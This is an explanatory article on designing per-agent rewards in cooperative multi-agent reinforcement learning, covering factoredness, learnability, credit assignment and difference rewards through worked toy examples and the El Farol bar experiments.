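# When per-agent rewards agree with the team objective in cooperative multi-agent learning

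## Team objectives and per-agent rewards

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of learning programs (agents) acts in one environment and shares one goal. The team objective, G, scores the team's joint behaviour. Agent i learns by trial and error to increase its own reward, g_i, which may be G itself or another signal chosen by the system's designer. Much of the theory concerns the relation between g_i and G, in particular whether agent i also raises G when it raises g_i.

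In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) called G the "world utility" and asked which private utilities a designer should give agents so that G is high when the agents pursue them successfully. They considered systems too large for a central controller to decide everything, such as communication networks, constellations of satellites and large chemical plants. They warned of the tragedy of the commons, in which individual greed lowers the total for everyone. Governments try to prevent such outcomes by changing people's existing incentives, for instance through anti-trust law. The designer of artificial agents has more freedom because the agents have no motives until someone writes their reward functions.

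### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to favor the actions that brought more reward. The agent's policy, π_i, assigns a probability π_i(a_i | h_i) to each available action a_i, given the agent's history h_i, which is everything it has observed and done so far. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards weighted less.

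Some methods learn values first and derive the policy from them. The action value Q(h, a) is the expected return after taking action a at history h and then following a given policy. Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, moves its current estimate of Q(h, a) part of the way toward the reward just received plus the highest estimated value at the next step. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

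Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, plays out an episode, records the return R, and updates the policy's parameters θ_i like this:

θ_i ← θ_i + α (R − b) ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i)

Here α is a small step size, and the gradient term points in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average return from that situation. An action becomes more probable if the return that follows it is above b, and less probable if the return is below b. A baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction (Amato, 2026, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Many methods also train a critic, a learned estimate of value that replaces the raw return.

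A team adds two complications. The score depends on the joint action, which is the list of every agent's action, and each agent usually sees only part of the environment (partial observability). The score is written G(a_i, a_-i), where a_i is agent i's action and a_-i is the actions of all the other agents. The standard model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), captures both complications. At every step each agent acts on its own history, the environment changes, and the team receives one joint reward. Finding the best policies in such a model is very hard even when all the rules are known. Amato gives the worst-case computation time for a finite number of steps as essentially doubly exponential.

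Training often takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to more information than any single agent. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use the true state, the other agents' policies or a joint value estimate during training, but each trained agent must act on its own history alone. The idea goes back to the team decision theory of the 1950s, and according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024), nobody has yet defined it formally.

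The last term comes from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can increase its own reward by changing its policy alone. If every agent's reward is G, then at an equilibrium no agent can raise G alone, but two agents might still raise it by changing their policies together.

### Two agents and two sites

A small example shows the difficulty. Two agents each choose, once and at the same time, between site A, worth 10, and site B, worth 6. A site counts only once, however many agents visit it. If the agents split up, G is 16. If both go to A, G is 10, and if both go to B, it is 6.

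Two rewards suggest themselves. One pays each agent the value of the site it visited, and the other pays both agents G.

| Agent 1, Agent 2 | G | Paid by site: g_1, g_2 | Paid by team score: g_1, g_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A, B | 16 | 10, 6 | 16, 16 |
| B, A | 16 | 6, 10 | 16, 16 |
| B, B | 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

A per-site reward is easy to learn from. An agent always receives 10 for visiting A and 6 for visiting B, whatever the other agent does, so it needs to try each site only once. But both agents learn to go to A, which makes G 10 when it could be 16. If one of them switches to B, G rises by 6 but that agent's own reward falls by 4, so learning sends it back to A. Both agents going to A is the only Nash equilibrium under this reward, so further training will not help. The problem is that the reward counts A's value twice, giving the agents 20 in total for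 a result worth 10.

Rewards that depend only on an agent's own part of the task are called local rewards. According to *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020), agents with local rewards have no rational incentive to help one another and often become greedy.

Giving each agent the team score G as its reward removes the conflict. If both agents are at A and one switches to B, its reward rises from 10 to 16. But an agent can no longer work out its own contribution from its reward. When the agents split up, both receive 16, although the visit to A added 10 and the visit to B added 6. When both go to A, each receives 10, although either one could have stayed at home without lowering G.

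An agent's reward can also change when its own behavior doesn't. An agent that always goes to A gets 10 when its partner goes there too and 16 when it doesn't. If the partner chooses at random with equal odds, A gives 13 on average and B gives 11, so A looks better. But the partner makes the same comparison and also shifts toward A. If p is the probability that the partner goes to A, then A gives 16 − 6p on average and B gives 6 + 10p, so B is better once p passes 5/8. The agent's earlier estimate of B is then out of date, and both agents may switch at the same moment and end up together at B.

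Researchers call an environment that shifts in this way non-stationary. Non-stationarity is the main problem with independent Q-learning, in which each agent runs ordinary Q-learning on the joint reward and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The method can work well in practice, but Amato notes that it may never converge. By contrast, Peshkin and colleagues showed in 2000 that if all agents follow their own policy gradients of the shared reward, on the same data and at the same time, the combined update is identical to the gradient of the joint policy, and the team reaches a local optimum. The shared reward therefore does lead the agents in the right direction, but noise makes that direction hard to estimate.

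### The credit-assignment problem

The credit-assignment problem is to determine how much each agent or action contributed to a shared result. Researchers trace it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. A single agent faces this problem over time, because a reward at the end of an episode may be due entirely to one early action. In a team, the problem also includes determining which agents contributed.

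Splitting the outcome equally seldom makes sense, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes. In the two-site example, half of G is G on a smaller scale, so it carries no more information about who did what. Poor credit assignment can also produce a "lazy agent". After one agent has found a useful policy, a second agent's exploration tends to lower the shared reward, so the second agent learns to do little. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that partial observability worsens the problem, because an agent has no reliable information about how its teammates behaved.

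With two agents all this is an inconvenience. With many it becomes a serious cost, and in 2005 Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, put a lower bound on it. Their problem is about as simple as a team problem can be. Each of n agents picks one of two actions, once. One action is right and earns a local reward of 1, the other earns 0, and the global reward is the average over the team. A learner that sees only this average receives, on each trial, one of n + 1 possible numbers. After m trials it can have seen at most (n + 1)^m different records, so it can output at most that many different policies. Now let a coin toss decide which action is right for each agent. Any particular policy then has only a tiny chance, shrinking exponentially with n, of being right for nearly everyone. The learner therefore needs enough trials to have a very large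 number of policies within reach, and the proof gives

m ≥ (0.32 n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1).

The number of trials grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights, which might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. This figure leaves out the constant and the logarithm. With both included, the formula gives about 2,800 trials, which is still more than seven years at one trial a day.

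The same paper proves that a learner with access to the local rewards can manage with a number of trials that grows only as log n, provided that each agent directly influences only a few neighbours. The learner uses the local rewards as data to estimate a model of the whole system, then searches for the policy that does best on the global reward, G, in that model. The proof therefore doesn't show that each agent should be trained on its own local reward. The paper also tests agents that simply pursue their own local rewards, in a simulated computer network where machines fail and need rebooting. These agents learned much faster than agents that received the global reward, but they had no guarantee of reaching the cooperative optimum.

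Le and Ta (2026) examined the same trade-off in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*. They trained one algorithm with summed rewards and with separate rewards on level-based foraging, a grid-world game in which agents collect food. Training on the summed reward converged in both of the scenarios they report, but with noise that grows with the number of agents. Agents can learn faster from separate rewards, especially in large teams, but they can settle on poor joint behaviour where the task requires cooperation. Le and Ta's method credits an agent with a teammate's reward only if the agent's action could already have influenced it. This reduces noise more when agents interact loosely, and if every agent immediately affects every other, the method is equivalent to learning from the sum.

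### The question

A useful agent reward must respond clearly to the agent's own actions and must not reward the agent for making the team worse off. Rewarding agents by site meets only the first requirement. Rewarding them by team score meets the second, but the reward responds less clearly to each agent's actions as more agents join. The theory of when a reward that an agent can learn from also serves the team starts from a condition called factoredness. A reward g_i is factored if it ranks agent i's actions in the same order as the team objective G when the other agents' actions stay fixed.

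The question has come up again with systems of language models, in which a model called the orchestrator divides a task among subagents, other instances of a language model that each work on one part. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, identifies the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot as the clearest public case of an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents for Kimi K2.5 and up to 300 for K2.6, but no outside group has reproduced these figures.

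The older theory applies to language models with little change. Amato describes recent work that treats collaborating language models as a Dec-POMDP, in which the prompt is an agent's observation, a complete response is one action, and all the models share a joint reward. The credit problem remains, and long episodes make it worse. Zhang's (2026) survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites one software-engineering setup in which a single agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per task. If the agent learns only from the final outcome, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in full, only seven deal explicitly with how one agent's action changes what another agent does later.

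The two-site problem has a counterpart when an orchestrator sends two subagents to search for information. If each is rewarded for whatever it finds, both do best by looking in the most obvious place. Duplicated work of this kind already occurs in systems not trained as a team. Amato reports an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of 1,642 execution traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, in which one of the recurring failures was agents repeating work already done.

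## Factoredness, learnability and the conflict between them

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA's Ames Research Center built a theory of what an agent's reward must do for the team. They called a team of reward-seeking agents with an overall score a collective. Their theory starts with a way to judge an agent's action that doesn't depend on the size of the agent's reward.

### Scoring an action against its alternatives

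Wolpert and Tumer had two objections to judging an agent's choice by its raw reward. First, doubling every reward, or making any other change that preserves their order, changes the numbers but not which actions are better. Second, an agent should not look bad for missing a score that its teammates had already put out of reach. So they compared each action with the others the agent could have taken, with its teammates' actions held fixed. The agent's "intelligence" is the share of those actions that would have done no better. The name is misleading, because the measure is a percentile and does not distinguish skill from luck.

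Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, write the intelligence of agent i with respect to a function U, at the joint action z, as

N_i,U(z) = ∫ dμ(z′) Θ[U(z) − U(z′)]

z′ runs over the joint actions that differ from z only in agent i's part, and the weights μ add up to 1. The step function Θ is 1 when U(z) is larger than U(z′) and 0 when it is smaller. For the best action to score 1, ties must count as 1, because every action ties with itself. With only a few actions, the integral is a weighted count.

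U can be the agent's own reward g_i or the team objective G, so each agent has two intelligences. Suppose both agents in the two-site example are at A and each receives the value of its site. Each gets 10 and would have got 6 at B, so its intelligence with respect to its own reward is 1, the highest possible score. But if either one had gone to B instead, G would have risen from 10 to 16, so each agent's intelligence with respect to G is only 1/2, the lowest score possible with two actions.

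When every agent has an intelligence of 1 with respect to its own reward, the team is at a Nash equilibrium.

### The central equation

Let s stand for whatever the designer controls, such as the choice of reward functions. Let N_g be the list of all the agents' intelligences with respect to their own rewards, and N_G the same list with respect to G. Wolpert and Tumer's central equation gives the probability of each value of G once the designer has fixed s:

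P(G | s) = ∫ dN_G P(G | N_G, s) ∫ dN_g P(N_G | N_g, s) P(N_g | s)

The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for every system and learning algorithm and can't predict anything by itself. It is useful because it splits one vague aim, a high G, into three conditions that a designer can work on separately.

| Factor | What a high G requires | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| P(N_g given s) | Agents usually find actions that rank near the top for their own rewards | Learnability |
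| P(N_G given N_g and s) | Actions that rank high for an agent's own reward also rank high for G | Factoredness |
| P(G given N_G and s) | G is high when no agent can improve it much alone | Search methods that escape poor local solutions |

Factoredness makes N_g and N_G equal at every joint action, which is the ideal form of the middle factor. Learnability pushes the entries of N_g toward 1. Neither controls the last factor, because a team can be stuck at a mediocre G that no single agent can raise. That problem is addressed by methods such as simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early in a search. Tumer and Wolpert report in *A Survey of Collectives* that a hybrid that works on all three factors outperformed simulated annealing alone by more than two orders of magnitude.

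The same survey compares a collective to a company, where the bottom line corresponds to G and each employee's pay package to g_i. Stock options make pay factored, since what is good for the employee is then also good for the company. They tend to work better in small companies. In a large company the options are still factored, but they have low learnability because an employee can hardly see any effect of a day's work on the share price.

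### What counts as factored

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, give the formal definition. A system is factored if, for each agent i,

g_i(C(ζ)) ≥ g_i(C(ζ′)) ⇔ G(C(ζ)) ≥ G(C(ζ′))

for every pair of starting states ζ and ζ′ that differ only in agent i's part. C(ζ) is the whole history that unfolds from the starting state ζ. The teammates therefore start out the same in both histories, but they may react differently later on, and the comparison includes the effects of those reactions. In a game with a single move, such as the two-site example, C drops out and the condition compares two actions of one agent while the other agent's action stays fixed.

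Because of the double arrow, a reward that never changes isn't factored unless G never changes either. Such a reward can't lead an agent to harm the team, but it gives good and bad actions the same value.

The definition covers changes by one agent at a time and ignores what happens to the other agents' rewards. Wolpert and colleagues contrast it with the condition that any change that makes all the agents better off must also raise G. Every reward scheme in which the agents' rewards add up to G meets this condition, but such schemes can still lead to a tragedy of the commons.

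In the two-site example, suppose that the agents at a site share its value equally, so that the rewards always add up to G, and that B is worth 4 instead of 6. If both agents go to A, each gets 5. An agent would get only 4 by moving to B, so it stays at A, although moving would raise G from 10 to 14. With B worth 6, the same rule is factored, because the agent that moves gets 6 instead of 5. Whether equal sharing is factored thus depends on the values of the sites, which a designer may not know in advance.

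A theorem describes all the factored rewards at once. In Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, the condition is that agent i's reward can take the form

g_i = Φ_i(z_-i, G), with Φ_i increasing in G,

where z_-i is the part of the system that agent i does not affect. For each thing the teammates might do, the designer may stretch, squeeze or shift G as much as he likes, as long as the order of the values survives. The shift can be different for every combination of the teammates' actions. This leaves a very large family of factored rewards, of which G itself is only the most obvious member. The payoffs known as difference rewards also belong to it, and they use this freedom to subtract much of the effect of the other agents.

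### Learnability and opacity

Wolpert and colleagues define learnability as a ratio of two sensitivities. The numerator is how much agent i's reward changes with a small change in agent i's own state, and the denominator is how much it changes with a small change in the states of all the other agents:

λ_i = ‖∇_i g_i‖ / ‖∇_-i g_i‖

High learnability means that the agent's reward mostly reflects what the agent did. Opacity is the reciprocal of learnability, so a reward with high opacity mostly reflects what the other agents did. If the other agents have no influence on the reward, opacity is zero, learnability is infinite, and the reward is called "perfectly learnable".

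Tumer and Wolpert later replaced the gradients with a statistical version, which is closer to what a learning program actually experiences. For two actions a and a′ it is, in simplified form,

Λ = |E(U | a) − E(U | a′)| / √(average over actions of Var(U | a))

The numerator is the gap between the average rewards of the two actions. The denominator measures how widely the reward varies when the agent's action stays the same. Λ is therefore a signal-to-noise ratio. Tumer and Wolpert connect it to the central equation by showing formally that if one reward has a higher Λ than another for every pair of actions, then, after suitable scaling, the agent's expected intelligence is also higher with respect to the first reward. The scaling matters because the absolute size of the rewards affects how randomly many learning rules choose actions.

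### Measuring the two properties

The definition of factored allows only yes or no, and many useful rewards miss it slightly. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, turned it into a matter of degree. Take a state z and list the alternatives z′ that differ from it only in agent i's part. The degree of factoredness is the share of these alternatives for which

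(g_i(z) − g_i(z′)) (G(z) − G(z′)) > 0

The product is positive when the agent's reward and G move in the same direction. Agogino and Tumer point out that giving every agent G as its reward yields a degree of factoredness of 1. Under the formula as printed, this is true only if every change alters G, because a product of zero doesn't count as agreement. If many actions in a task don't affect G, users of the measure have to decide how to count ties.

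The two-site example has no ties. If each agent's reward is the value of the site it visits, an agent that switches from A to B always has its reward fall from 10 to 6. If its partner is at B, G also falls, from 16 to 6. If its partner is at A, G rises from 10 to 16. The reward agrees with G for one of the partner's two choices, so its degree of factoredness is 0.5, which is chance level.

That figure treats the partner's two choices as equally likely. The degree is 1 when the partner is at B and 0 when the partner is at A. Under this reward both agents learn to go to A, so training brings the degree down to 0. Agogino and Tumer sampled the states for their measurements from agents that acted at random, and they note that states recorded during learning could give different results. The difference was small in their own task, but it would be large in the two-site task.

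Their measure of learnability also works on pairs of states. For a state z and an alternative z′, it is

L = |g_i(z) − g_i(z with agent i's part from z′)| / |g_i(z) − g_i(z with everyone else's part from z′)|

and the learnability at z is the average of L over the alternatives. In the two-site example each agent has only one alternative, so the calculation is short. If both agents receive G and both are at A, a switch by agent 1 changes its reward by 6, and so does a switch by agent 2, which gives a ratio of 1. If agent 1 is at A and agent 2 at B, the two changes are 10 and 6, and the ratio is about 1.7. Over all four outcomes the average is about 1.07.

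| Reward | Degree of factoredness, partner at random | Learnability, averaged over the four outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the visited site | 0.5 | Infinite |
| Team objective G | 1 | About 1.07 |

In larger teams, an average of ratios can become infinite, however noisy the reward is otherwise. This happens when the teammates' changes cancel out for just one of the alternatives, which makes that ratio's denominator zero. The signal-to-noise version doesn't have this problem.

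A learnability of about 1 is not much of a handicap with two agents, but the problem grows when many agents share the same reward. Suppose 50 independent pairs play the two-site game at the same time, each with its own two sites. All 100 agents choose at random, and each receives G, the sum of the 50 pair scores. For any one agent, choosing A instead of B raises G by 2 on average (13 against 11 for its own pair). A single pair scores 10, 16, 16 or 6 with equal probability, which has a variance of 18. The other 49 pairs together contribute a variance of 882, or a standard deviation of about 30. Each agent therefore has to detect a difference of 2 in a reward that typically varies by about 30 because of the other pairs' choices.

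For a gap of 2 to be twice its standard error, the agent needs to try each action about 1,800 times. If it received only its own pair's score, about 34 tries of each action would be enough. The noise grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so the number of tries needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs. These figures assume that the other agents keep choosing at random, but learning agents do not.

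### Why a reward cannot in general have both

Tumer and Wolpert state that a collective cannot, in general, both be factored and have infinite learnability for all its agents. The two-site example shows why. A reward with infinite learnability depends only on the agent's own action, so it ranks A and B the same way whatever the partner does. G ranks B higher when the partner is at A and A higher when the partner is at B, so no fixed ranking can match G in both cases.

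The same argument works for any team. A reward can be both factored and perfectly learnable only if G ranks the agent's actions in the same order whatever the others do. This holds when G is a sum of separate parts, one for each agent, but not when the agents need to coordinate, because the right action for one then depends on what another is doing. An agent can learn to coordinate only from a reward that depends on its teammates' behaviour, and that dependence makes the reward harder to learn from.

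Agogino and Tumer put the conflict more strongly, writing that in general a highly factored reward will have low learnability and a highly learnable one low factoredness. This is a fair rule of thumb for the two extremes, the per-site reward and the shared score, but the 50 pairs show that a gain in learnability doesn't always require a loss of factoredness. Rewarding each agent with its own pair's score is just as factored as rewarding it with G, because the other 49 pairs add the same amount to G whichever site the agent picks. The change cuts the number of tries from about 1,800 to about 34. The only noise that has to stay is the partner's, because the partner's choice affects which site is better.

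Agogino and Tumer used their two measures to compare rewards before training anything. In their main task, 30 simulated rovers move around a plane for 15 steps and observe points of interest. Observations are more valuable the closer the rover is to the point, and only the closest observation of each point counts toward G. Movement is noisy, and each rover senses only rough totals of nearby points and rovers. One candidate reward credits a rover for every point it observes, even if another rover got closer, so like the per-site reward, it counts the same information several times. This reward has infinite learnability. But in a setting with 15 points worth 3 on one side and a single point worth 10 on the other, it was anti-factored over much of one region of the state space, meaning that changes that raised the rover's reward lowered G more often than not. The shared score generally had low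 learnability but was learnable enough close to the points of interest.

Neither finding required a training run, because both measures depend only on the task and the reward. Agogino and Tumer report that choosing a reward this way was about a hundred times faster in a harder version of the task, where 100 points appeared in new places each episode. The measures can't fully replace training, because they describe a reward only at the states chosen for sampling, and the agents may reach other states.

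### The bar experiments

Wolpert and colleagues ran the clearest test of the theory on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur posed in 1994. Each week, every agent picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night on which x agents come is worth

φ(x) = α x exp(−x/6)

to the team, where α sets how much that night matters. An empty bar is worth nothing and a packed one almost nothing, and the best attendance is 6. G is the sum over the seven nights. There were 168 agents, four times as many as the bar could comfortably hold in a week. In one setting all seven nights counted equally, and in the other only one night counted.

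The agents were simple. Each kept an estimate of the reward for each night, moved the estimate for the night it had just attended toward the reward it received, and then chose its next night at random, favouring those with higher estimates. The choices became less random over time. All the agents used the same learning settings, and only the reward differed. Wolpert and colleagues compared three:

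- The shared reward gave every agent G.
- Equal division split each night's value equally among those who came.
- The "Wonderful Life" reward, a difference reward, gave each agent G minus what G would have been without it.

With equal division, the rewards add up to G. In the setting where all nights count equally, an agent that goes on a night with x people gets exp(−x/6), so every agent looks for the emptiest night. The crowd ends up spread evenly, with about 24 people a night, four times the ideal number. In the best arrangement, six agents go on each of six nights and the other 132 go on the seventh, which adds almost nothing to G.

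Equal division breaks up that arrangement. An agent on the ruined night receives practically nothing and would get about 0.31 by joining one of the good nights. Its move lowers the value of the good night only from about 2.21 to 2.18, so the agent gains far more than the team loses. The other agents on the ruined night have the same reason to move, and all the good nights fill up.

The table gives the results when all nights counted equally, with the week-2,000 figures taken from a typical run. It also gives the convergence time when only one night counted.

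| Reward | Attendance in week 2,000 | Team score in week 2,000 | Weeks to converge, all nights equal | Weeks to converge, one night counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful Life | 6 on each of six nights, 132 on the other | 13.05 | Under about 220 | About 250 |
| Shared G | Still far from the optimum | 6.01 | 6,500 | 1,250 |
| Equal division | Spread evenly | 3.25 | Poor, and got worse | Poor, and got worse |

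Agents reached the optimum with both the shared reward and the Wonderful Life reward, as the theory predicts for factored rewards that they can eventually learn from. Wolpert and colleagues put the ratio of the two rewards' learnabilities at about 11, but agents took five times as long with the shared reward when one night counted and more than 30 times as long when all nights did. The ratio therefore correctly predicted which reward would be faster, but not by how much.

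They also varied the number of agents in the setting with one important night, and compared the scores after 2,000 weeks. Equal division did badly at every team size. The shared reward did well with few agents but got worse as the team grew, because each agent's effect on G became harder to find among everyone else's. This problem was much worse when all seven nights counted. Team size hardly affected scores under the Wonderful Life reward.

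*Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* compares the shared reward with three versions of the difference reward, using 60 agents that attended between one and six nights a week. Wolpert and Tumer reported results for each reward at the amount of randomness in the agents' choices that worked best for it, which partly addresses the concern that identical learning settings may have suited one reward better than another. The shared reward still did poorly in every variant, and one of the difference rewards did poorly when agents attended only a few nights. All four rewards are factored, so factoredness can't explain the gaps between them. Learnability is the natural explanation, and the rewards with poor learnability also worked over a narrower range of settings. The later *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) also reports that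 rewards designed for high learnability did better than the shared one.

The bar is an easy case in some ways, because the agents affect one another only through attendance, the formula for G is known exactly, and calculating a night's value with one fewer person takes one line of arithmetic. An agent needs only the attendance on its own night to compute its Wonderful Life reward, while the shared reward requires the attendance on all seven nights.

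### Learning from the shared score alone

The bar results come from one simple learning rule, and a cleverer rule might learn more from the global reward. But Bagnell and Ng proved a lower bound that limits the possible improvement for every algorithm that learns only from that reward. The bound grows almost in proportion to the number of agents.

Their worst case is a team whose n members each have one right and one wrong action and share the average score. It involves no conflict between factoredness and learnability. Whether an agent's action is right doesn't depend on what the others do, so the local reward is both factored and perfectly learnable, and an agent can learn from it in a single trial. The bound therefore measures only the effect of poor learnability, in a task that requires no coordination.

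The signal-to-noise calculation from the 50 pairs gives nearly the same growth as the bound. If everyone chooses at random, an agent that picks the right action raises the average by 1/n, while the others' choices move it by about 1/(2√n). An agent that compares the average score after each of its two actions needs about 2(n − 1) tries of each before the gap is twice its standard error, or about 200 tries of each for 100 agents. The bound for 100 agents is only about 7 trials, so a better algorithm might need far fewer. But the bound grows as n divided by the logarithm of n, so for any algorithm that sees only the shared score, the number of trials must grow almost as fast as the team.

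To avoid this growth, a learner needs information that the shared score doesn't contain. Bagnell and Ng's faster method used the local rewards. In the bar problem, agents used the attendance on a single night, which let them learn from a factored reward almost as easily in a large team as in a small one.

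## Difference rewards

A difference reward pays agent i the team objective minus a term that agent i's own action does not affect:

g_i(a_i, a_-i) = G(a_i, a_-i) − F(a_-i)

F can be any function of the teammates' actions. In practice, designers nearly always use G, recalculated with some other action in place of the agent's real one. The reward then measures how much better the team did with the real action than it would have with the substitute.

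Every reward of this form is factored, whatever F is. If the teammates' actions stay fixed and agent i switches from a_i to a_i′, F has the same value before and after, so it drops out:

g_i(a_i, a_-i) − g_i(a_i′, a_-i) = G(a_i, a_-i) − G(a_i′, a_-i)

When only one agent changes its action, its reward and the team objective change by the same amount. A badly chosen F makes the reward noisier, but it can't give the agent a higher reward for an action that is worse for the team.

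The subtraction removes noise because most of what the teammates do adds the same amount to both terms. In the example of 50 independent pairs playing the two-site game, let F be the value of G with agent i at home. The scores of the other 49 pairs appear in both G and F, so they cancel, leaving only the agent's effect on its own pair. In Bagnell and Ng's problem, where G is the average of n separate local rewards, the subtraction leaves each agent with its own local reward divided by n, which contains no noise. This doesn't contradict their lower bound, because calculating F requires information that the shared score doesn't contain.

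### Choosing what to subtract

The simplest choice is to calculate G as if the agent had done nothing. This is the reward from the bar experiments that Wolpert and Tumer named the Wonderful Life utility, after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what his town would have been like without him. In its general form, it replaces the agent's action with any action fixed in advance, the clamping parameter CL_i:

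WLU_i = G(a_i, a_-i) − G(CL_i, a_-i)

In the two-site game, the natural default action is to stay home. If the partner is at A, the team gets 10 without the agent. Going to A as well adds nothing, and going to B adds 6. If the partner is at B, going to A adds 10 and going to B adds nothing. The table compares these rewards with G and with a third reward, the aristocrat utility, for a partner that picks each site half the time.

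| Reward | Agent's action | Partner at A | Partner at B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | A | 10 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| G | B | 16 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Default "stay home" | A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Default "stay home" | B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Aristocrat utility | A | −3 | +5 | +1 | 4 |
| Aristocrat utility | B | +3 | −5 | −1 | 4 |

The gap between the averages for A and B is 2 under all three rewards. With only one pair, the stay-home default doesn't reduce the noise, since it just swaps the standard deviations of 3 and 5. It helps when other pairs are playing, because G gets noisier with every pair that joins, while the difference reward's standard deviations stay at 5 and 3. With the difference reward, about 34 tries of each action are therefore enough for any number of pairs.

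The default action also matters. If the designer fixed it at "go to A", the reward for A would always be 0, and the reward for B would be 6 or −10, with a standard deviation of 8. That reward would still be factored, but the agent would need about 64 tries of each action to tell which is better.

Wolpert and Tumer therefore looked for the best default. They write each action as a row of zeros with a single 1, so the third of three actions is (0, 0, 1). Doing nothing is (0, 0, 0), and the average action is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). No agent can take a third of each action, but G can often still be computed from these numbers. They report that clamping to the average almost always gives a far better G than clamping to nothing. Clamping to nothing is close to an older idea in economics, making each person bear the costs and benefits they cause for others.

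Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, found a similar effect in a simulation of 100 people who each choose three of four music formats. A format's value to a person depends on how many people use it and on the choices of that person's friends. Subtracting the value of G with the person using all four formats worked better than subtracting its value with the person using none. Each person uses three formats, which is much closer to four than to none.

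### The aristocrat utility

Clamping to the average action approximates a reward that Wolpert and Tumer call the aristocrat utility. This one averages the outcomes instead of the actions:

AU_i = G(a_i, a_-i) − Σ π_i(a′) G(a′, a_-i)

The sum runs over all of agent i's possible actions a′, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. If the agent chooses between A and B with equal probability and its partner is at A, the average is (10 + 16)/2 = 13, so going to A earns −3 and going to B earns +3. If the partner is at B, the average is 11, and the rewards are +5 for A and −5 for B. The two constructions agree exactly if G evaluated at the average action equals the average of G, and Wolpert and Tumer expect the approximation to be good when G is fairly smooth.

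They show that, "under usually benign approximations", no other difference reward has better learnability than the aristocrat utility. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the agent chooses independently of its teammates, and measure the noise by the variance of its reward for each action, averaged over its actions. Let h(a_-i) be the average that the aristocrat utility subtracts. For any other term F,

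average variance = average variance of (G − h) + variance of (h − F)

The cross terms vanish because G − h averages to zero over the agent's own actions. The designer's choice of F affects only the last part, which is zero when F equals h or differs from it by a constant. In the two-site game, the first part is 16. The last part is 1 for both the stay-home default and G, where F is zero, so the aristocrat utility lowers the variance only from 17 to 16. With 50 pairs, the variance is still 16 for the aristocrat utility but 899 for G.

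In larger problems, the gain over a fixed default can be large. Tumer and Wolpert tested these rewards on a problem in which each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the goal is to bring the set's average error as close to zero as possible. With 100 agents and 200 learning steps, agents with the aristocrat utility did best, while agents that received G had trouble learning anything. As the number of devices rose to 1,000, the gap between agents with the aristocrat utility and a simple greedy search grew to as much as a factor of twenty. More devices provide more ways to cancel the errors, but only agents with the aristocrat utility improved by more than random choice did.

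A fixed default can also be enough. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents each choose a bin for one item, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with the Wonderful Life utility used about 3.5 bins on average, and agents with the shared objective used 7.8. Simulated annealing alone used 6.0, and annealing guided by the Wonderful Life agents used 3.3.

The aristocrat utility has what Wolpert and Tumer call a self-consistency problem. Its subtracted term depends on the agent's own action probabilities, which change as the agent learns from the reward. Suppose the agent in the two-site game learns to choose A 90% of the time. The subtracted average is then 10.6 instead of 13 when the partner is at A, and 15 instead of 11 when the partner is at B. The reward based on equal odds is no longer the aristocrat utility for the agent's actual behaviour. If the designer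 recalculates it, the agent's behaviour may change again.

The reward stays factored throughout, because on any given trial the subtracted term is the same for every action the agent might have taken. But an agent that has almost settled on A gets a reward close to 0 for A, even though A's value to the team hasn't changed, because A's result is by then nearly the same as the average. Comparing this reward with an estimate of B formed much earlier can be misleading, because the subtracted average was different then.

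Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari avoided the problem with a fixed assumption that the agent chooses uniformly. Wolpert and Tumer often preferred the Wonderful Life utility, whose default doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities. COMA, a later policy-gradient method, also avoids the problem, because the average it subtracts is a baseline and so doesn't change the expected update.

### Actions with delayed effects

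The proof that difference rewards are factored requires F not to depend on agent i's action. This is easy to ensure when each agent moves once, but in a longer task, an agent's early action can affect what its teammates find or do later.

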